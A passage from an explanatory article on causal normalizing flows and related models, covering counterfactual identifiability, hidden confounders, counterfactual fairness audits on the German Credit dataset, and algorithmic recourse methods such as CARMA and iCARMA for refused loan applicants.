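The defaulter's value is 0 plus a random number e, and a perfectly fitted flow converts this value to the percentile 50·e. With small instalments, only the lowest 30% default, so when e is above 0.6, the flow predicts that the borrower would have repaid. This happens in 40% of draws for the same borrower. That 40% is the right probability if small instalments never cause a default by someone who would otherwise have repaid. Without this assumption, any probability from 40% to 100% is consistent with the data.

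Xi and Bloem-Reddy, working in a general framework, similarly consider identifiability "highly unlikely" when outcomes are discrete and the unobserved variables are continuous, because a few categories carry too little information about a continuous quantity.

When the graph is only partly known, Javaloy and colleagues group the variables whose relationships are uncertain into blocks. If the analyst doesn't know whether income causes savings or savings cause income, the two form one block, which education causes. The flow orders the variables within the block arbitrarily. A version of the theorem still holds, but the flow recovers the noise of the block as a whole and may mix the noise of income with that of savings. It can estimate how education affects the two together, but not how income affects savings.

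Another approach is to average over the possible graphs. *CAFE* (2026) gives conditions under which each graph determines a single counterfactual outcome. With unlimited data, any remaining uncertainty about the outcome then comes from not knowing which graph is right.

### Hidden common causes

Training does not reveal when causal sufficiency fails, because a flexible flow can turn almost any continuous distribution into independent noise, including one that a hidden cause helped to produce. Javaloy and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method. The newer flow method in *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) also assumes there is no unobserved confounding.

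An analyst can at least ask how much a hidden cause would matter. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) does this by fixing the correlation ρ between the noise of a cause and that of its effect, training a flow under that assumption, and calculating the average causal effect for each ρ. We can do the calculation by hand for education and income in the chain. If u1 and u2 are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the effect of one unit of education that fits the data is

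2 − ρ/√(1 − ρ²)

With no correlation, the effect is 2. It falls to about 1.42 at ρ = 0.5 and to zero at about ρ = 0.89. All these correlations fit the data equally well, so the analyst has to judge which are realistic.

Additional variables can sometimes remove the ambiguity. In *Flow IV*, Braun, Peña and Daoud (2026) use an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment and shares no hidden causes with the outcome. A scholarship lottery might be an instrument for education if winning affected income only through education. They show that the data determine how the treatment affects the outcome if the standard conditions for instruments hold and the outcome equation is invertible and triangular.

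*DeCaFlow* (Almodóvar, Javaloy and colleagues, 2025), which Valera co-authored, addresses hidden causes more broadly. The model combines causal normalizing flows with variational inference, the approximate method that VACA also uses. The analyst supplies a graph that includes the hidden causes. After one round of training, DeCaFlow can estimate every effect that is derivable from the graph and the data using the do-calculus, Pearl's rules for interventions. Where those rules are not enough, it can sometimes use proxies, which are measured variables that carry information about a hidden cause. For example, if parental wealth is missing from the data, the value of the parents' home might be a proxy for it.

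Almodóvar and colleagues tested DeCaFlow on settings including Ecoli70, a dataset with three independent hidden causes and tens of observed variables, and report that it outperformed existing approaches across hundreds of queries. They also prove that a counterfactual is identifiable whenever the corresponding interventional query is. This cannot be true of arbitrary equations, since models A and B agree on every intervention but disagree on counterfactuals. DeCaFlow relaxes the assumption about hidden causes, but its counterfactual result must still restrict the form of the equations, as the original theorem does, in a way that rules out model B.

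## How are the models used for fairness and recourse?

Valera and her co-authors have applied VACA and the causal normalizing flow to automated lending. They use the models to check whether a classifier treats applicants differently because of their sex. They also use them for algorithmic recourse, which is advice on what a person can change to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. Both uses need counterfactuals about particular people, and nobody knows the true counterfactuals for real applicants.

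### Switching an applicant's sex

A classifier is counterfactually fair if its decision about a person would have stayed the same had a sensitive attribute, such as sex, been different. Leaving sex out of the data does not ensure this. If being a woman lowers a person's income and therefore her savings, a classifier that uses savings still depends indirectly on her sex.

Sánchez-Martin et al. and Javaloy et al. both studied this problem with German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, 690 of them men. It labels 700 applicants as good credit risks and 300 as bad. Both papers use a causal graph by Silvia Chiappa, which sorts seven variables into four blocks: sex, age, credit (the amount and the repayment history) and finances (checking account, savings and housing). The graph does not specify how the variables within a block affect one another.

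Both teams trained four kinds of classifier to predict credit risk, using different inputs:

- all seven variables
- all of them except sex
- only the variables that sex does not affect, such as age
- VACA's latent variables or the flow's exogenous variables, without the one for sex

The last kind of classifier compares each applicant with others of the same sex. Suppose men have average savings of 3 and women of 1. A man with savings of 4 and a woman with savings of 2 then both have a noise term of 1, so the classifier treats them alike. It can still use the fact that both save more than the average for their sex, which may help predict repayment.

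The table gives the results for support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. F1 combines the share of approved applicants who are good risks with the share of good risks who get approved. A higher F1 is better. Unfairness is the average change, in percentage points, in the predicted probability of good credit when VACA switches an applicant's sex.

| Inputs | F1, VACA study | Unfairness, VACA study | F1, flow study |
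|---|---|---|---|
| All variables | 71.7 | 14.0 | 76.0 |
| All except sex | 69.5 | 13.3 | 76.8 |
| Only variables that sex does not affect | 59.5 | 0.1 | 68.3 |
| Latent or exogenous variables, without the one for sex | 70.8 | 0.5 | 77.4 |

In the VACA study, removing sex from the classifier's inputs barely reduced unfairness, presumably because the other variables still carry most of its influence. Using only variables that sex does not affect nearly eliminated unfairness but lowered F1 by 12 points. The classifier that used latent variables was almost as fair, and its F1 was within a point of the classifier that used everything. In the flow study, unfairness was 2.8 for the classifier without sex and exactly 0 for the one that used exogenous variables.

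These F1 scores are useful only for comparing the four classifiers. Because 70% of the applicants are good risks, a bank that approved everybody would have an F1 of about 82, higher than that of any classifier in the table. It would also be perfectly counterfactually fair. Sánchez-Martin and colleagues gave bad risks extra weight in training, which makes a classifier refuse more people and tends to lower F1.

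### Why a score of zero proves little

Neither team could compare its audit with the true counterfactuals, so both checked that the classifiers ranked in the expected order of fairness, with the one that used all variables the least fair. This check does not test the size of the scores, and many models in which sex affects the other variables would pass it.

The two papers also define unfairness differently. The VACA paper averages the absolute differences between a person's probability of approval as one sex and as the other, but the formula in the flow paper averages the signed differences. Suppose a classifier would approve Anna only as a woman and Ben only as a man. The signed differences are −1 and 1, which average to 0, while the absolute differences average to 1. This cancelling might explain part of the gap between the unfairness scores of 13.3 and 2.8 for the classifiers that leave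 out sex, although the causal models and the training also differed.

The flow-based fair classifier scores 0 by construction. To simulate a change of sex, the flow changes only the noise term for sex, which this classifier does not use. The other noise terms stay the same, so the decision does too, even if the flow has learned the wrong equations.

The flow could learn the wrong equations here because the data code sex as binary, which allows a sign flip like the one in model B. Suppose a person's savings, measured from the average, are u for women and −u for men, where u is standard normal. The flow would treat savings as the noise term, and a classifier that approves everyone whose noise term is positive would get an unfairness score of 0. But under the true equations, switching a person's sex reverses the sign of their savings, so nearly every decision would change. The signed average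 would still be 0 even if the auditor knew the true equations, because as many people would gain approval as lose it.

The flow adds random numbers to discrete values, so two applicants with identical records can get different noise terms. A classifier that uses these terms could approve one applicant and refuse the other.

### What should a refused applicant change?

An example from Valera's work with Amir-Hossein Karimi and Bernhard Schölkopf shows why recourse needs a causal model. A bank approves a loan when income plus five times savings reaches 225,000. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 scores 200,000, so the bank refuses the loan.

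If income and savings were unrelated, the applicant would need an income of 100,000. But suppose that people save 30% of their income, give or take some noise:

savings = 0.3·income + u

For this applicant, u = 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. Each extra unit of income now adds 1 + 5·0.3 = 2.5 to the score, so a raise of 10,000 is enough. With an income of 85,000, savings rise to 28,000 and the score reaches 225,000. If the calculation ignored the effect of income on savings, the required raise would be 25,000, two and a half times as large.

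A bank would rarely know the equation for savings. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that without the true equations, no amount or type of data can guarantee recourse in general. Like the sign-flip examples, their proof uses two SCMs that match on all observations and interventions but differ on a counterfactual, so the same advice could work under one and fail under the other.

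The result does not apply to actions on features that affect no other feature. In the loan example, if the applicant put another 5,000 into savings, the bank could predict the new score without knowing any equation. For other actions, a causal normalizing flow gives a single answer only because it assumes monotonicity.

Karimi and colleagues propose two ways to give advice that will probably work. Both fit a separate model for each variable given its direct causes.

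One method assumes that normally distributed noise is added to an unknown function. It uses Gaussian processes, which give a probability distribution over possible functions instead of a single best fit, so it produces a range of counterfactuals for the individual applicant. It then looks for the action that takes the least effort among those whose expected approval probability exceeds 0.5 by a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty.

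The other makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It uses conditional variational autoencoders to estimate how an action would affect people similar to the applicant, which is an interventional query, so its advice is less personal. If u is symmetric around 0 in the loan example, half of all people with an income of 90,000 would be approved, so the method would advise an income of 90,000 without a safety margin. Our applicant, who saves 2,500 more than expected, needs only 85,000. Somebody who saves 2,500 less than expected needs 95,000 and would still be rejected after following the advice.

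### CARMA: learning to give advice

Earlier methods of causal recourse solve a new optimization problem for each applicant. They have to choose which features to change and by how much, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Majumdar and Valera (2024), in *CARMA*, instead train neural networks to predict the best action directly. Their system works as follows:

1. A causal generative model, trained beforehand, converts a refused applicant's features into noise terms. This is usually a causal normalizing flow, but VACA also works.
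2. A "mask network" uses these terms to choose which features to change.
3. An "action network" chooses new noise terms for those features.
4. The generative model converts the result back into features, including any effects on other features.
5. The bank's classifier evaluates the new features.

Training penalizes large changes to the chosen features and any outcome that falls short of a clear approval. It also pulls the probability of choosing each feature towards a preset value, normally 0.5. Training the networks requires no examples of good advice, but it requires access to the classifier's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in its inputs.

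Majumdar and Valera tested CARMA on seven datasets generated from known equations. The largest is modeled on German Credit and has seven features, four of which applicants can change: education, loan amount, income and savings. They compared CARMA with an "oracle", which uses the true equations and solves each case separately, and with DiCE-VAE, a fast non-causal method.

| Loan dataset | Oracle | CARMA | DiCE-VAE |
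|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (squared change × 100) | 6.25 | 6.69 | 13.32 |
| Features changed per person | 1.88 | 2.89 | 4.00 |
| Time per person | 54 seconds | 1.2 milliseconds | 0.5 milliseconds |

CARMA's recommendations had about half the cost of DiCE-VAE's, and almost all of them worked when Majumdar and Valera checked them against the true equations. The paper's text gives different costs for CARMA and the oracle, 7.13 and 5.19, which would make CARMA's disadvantage relative to the oracle larger.

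CARMA's recommendations were also less focused than the oracle's. They often included a change in education that was too close to zero to be much use to a real applicant. CARMA tended to recommend smaller reductions in loan amount to many people, while the oracle recommended large reductions to a few and no change to most.

With VACA in place of the flow, CARMA took almost twice as long and its advice required larger changes to more features, but about 99% of the advice still worked. CARMA is designed to clear the approval threshold by a margin. Its advice has an average predicted approval probability of 0.85, compared with 0.63 for the oracle's, and this margin probably keeps some errors in the counterfactuals from making the advice fail.

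### Advice for people with different constraints

CARMA assumes that everybody can change the same features. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its version, iCARMA, people state in advance which features they cannot change, and can rank or score the others by difficulty. A causal model can distinguish between changing a feature directly and changing it through another feature. For example, somebody might be unable to increase their savings directly, such as by selling possessions, but still be able to save more by earning more.

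Budde and colleagues simulated people's preferences. They used the loan dataset, this time with income, savings, loan amount and loan duration as the changeable features, and varied how many of these each person could change. They also measured whether the advice was plausible, meaning that the flow assigns the person's new features at least as high a probability density as the old ones. The oracle had to give plausible advice, while iCARMA was only penalized for implausible advice.

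| Features a person can change | Oracle: advice works | iCARMA: advice works | iCARMA: advice is plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 100% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

When two features could be changed, iCARMA still found changes that would reverse nearly every refusal, but more than half of its solutions were implausible. Even the oracle, which searched using the true equations, found no plausible solution for nearly half of the people, which suggests that the problem is not only due to a weakness of neural networks.

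Budde and colleagues also ran tests on real data from GiveMeSomeCredit, a dataset of loan applicants. The success rate was 88% when people could change all four features and 75% when they could change only a random selection of them. Since the true equations are unknown, these figures depend on the flow's own counterfactuals.

Budde and colleagues describe the trade-offs from rankings as milder than those from strict limits, which is true of the success rate. When the penalty for changing a feature rose steadily with its rank, the share of people for whom iCARMA's recommendations included their least preferred feature fell from 85% to 3%, and more than 99% of the recommendations still worked. But plausibility fell from 89% to 53%, about as low as when people could change only two features.

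In another experiment, on fairness between groups, Budde and colleagues randomly assigned a race to each simulated applicant. Race affected only which two features a person could change. 90% of white applicants but only 5% of non-white applicants got a profile that favoured changing income and savings over loan amount and duration. This alone created racial gaps in the cost and plausibility of recourse, and non-white women fared worst. The experiment shows that an audit could miss such a gap if it assumed that everyone can change the same features. It is not evidence about real lending, because the inequality was built into the simulation.

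### When good advice fails

All of this advice depends on the causal graph. If the applicant in the loan example raises their income to 85,000 but this does not change their savings, the score will be only 210,000 and the bank will refuse again. Majumdar and Valera acknowledge that errors in the graph and hidden common causes could affect CARMA, and they hope that better generative models will help. However, a good fit alone does not show which graph is right. Averaging over several possible graphs, as *CAFE* does, would at least show that the advice is uncertain.

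Another problem is that recourse uses a counterfactual about the past as a forecast. The calculation assumes that the applicant will keep saving 2,500 more than expected while working towards a higher income. If a medical bill reduces u to 0, an income of 85,000 gives a score of only 212,500. The bank could add a safety margin. If it expects u to be 2,500 with a standard deviation of 1,000, it could plan for u to be 500, two standard deviations lower, and recommend an income of 89,000. Majumdar and Valera suggest that CARMA's cautious advice may be more robust to small changes in features, but leave this for future work.

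The bank may also change its classifier in the meantime. CARMA assumes that the classifier and the distribution of the data stay the same. Majumdar and Valera call for research on recourse that still works after such changes.

Even when the advice works, it may not make the applicant more likely to repay, because CARMA optimizes only the classifier's decision. An applicant could borrow 5,000 from a relative, put it into a savings account and get approved without becoming a better credit risk. If many people did this, savings would predict repayment less well and the bank would have a reason to change its rule. Majumdar and Valera recognize the difference between gaming a classifier and real improvement, and say that it needs thorough study. Budde and colleagues respond to a related concern by separating recourse from strategic classification, in which people change their features in advance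 and the classifier adapts. They define recourse as helping people deal with a fixed system. This definition clarifies the goal, but it does not stop applicants from gaming the system or banks from reacting.

Sánchez-Martin and colleagues urge users to understand their model's assumptions, verify them as far as possible and remember that the data may not determine a counterfactual. Javaloy and colleagues consider it essential to validate their method, for example with experimental data, before applying it to areas such as fair decision-making. An experiment could reveal a wrong graph or a hidden common cause, but not a sign flip.

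Budde and colleagues warn that recourse alone cannot ensure fair outcomes. People who receive advice they cannot follow may be blamed for being refused. The researchers suggest combining recourse with social interventions, in which governments or other institutions share the burden of change, but note that people might then have a reason to exaggerate their constraints.
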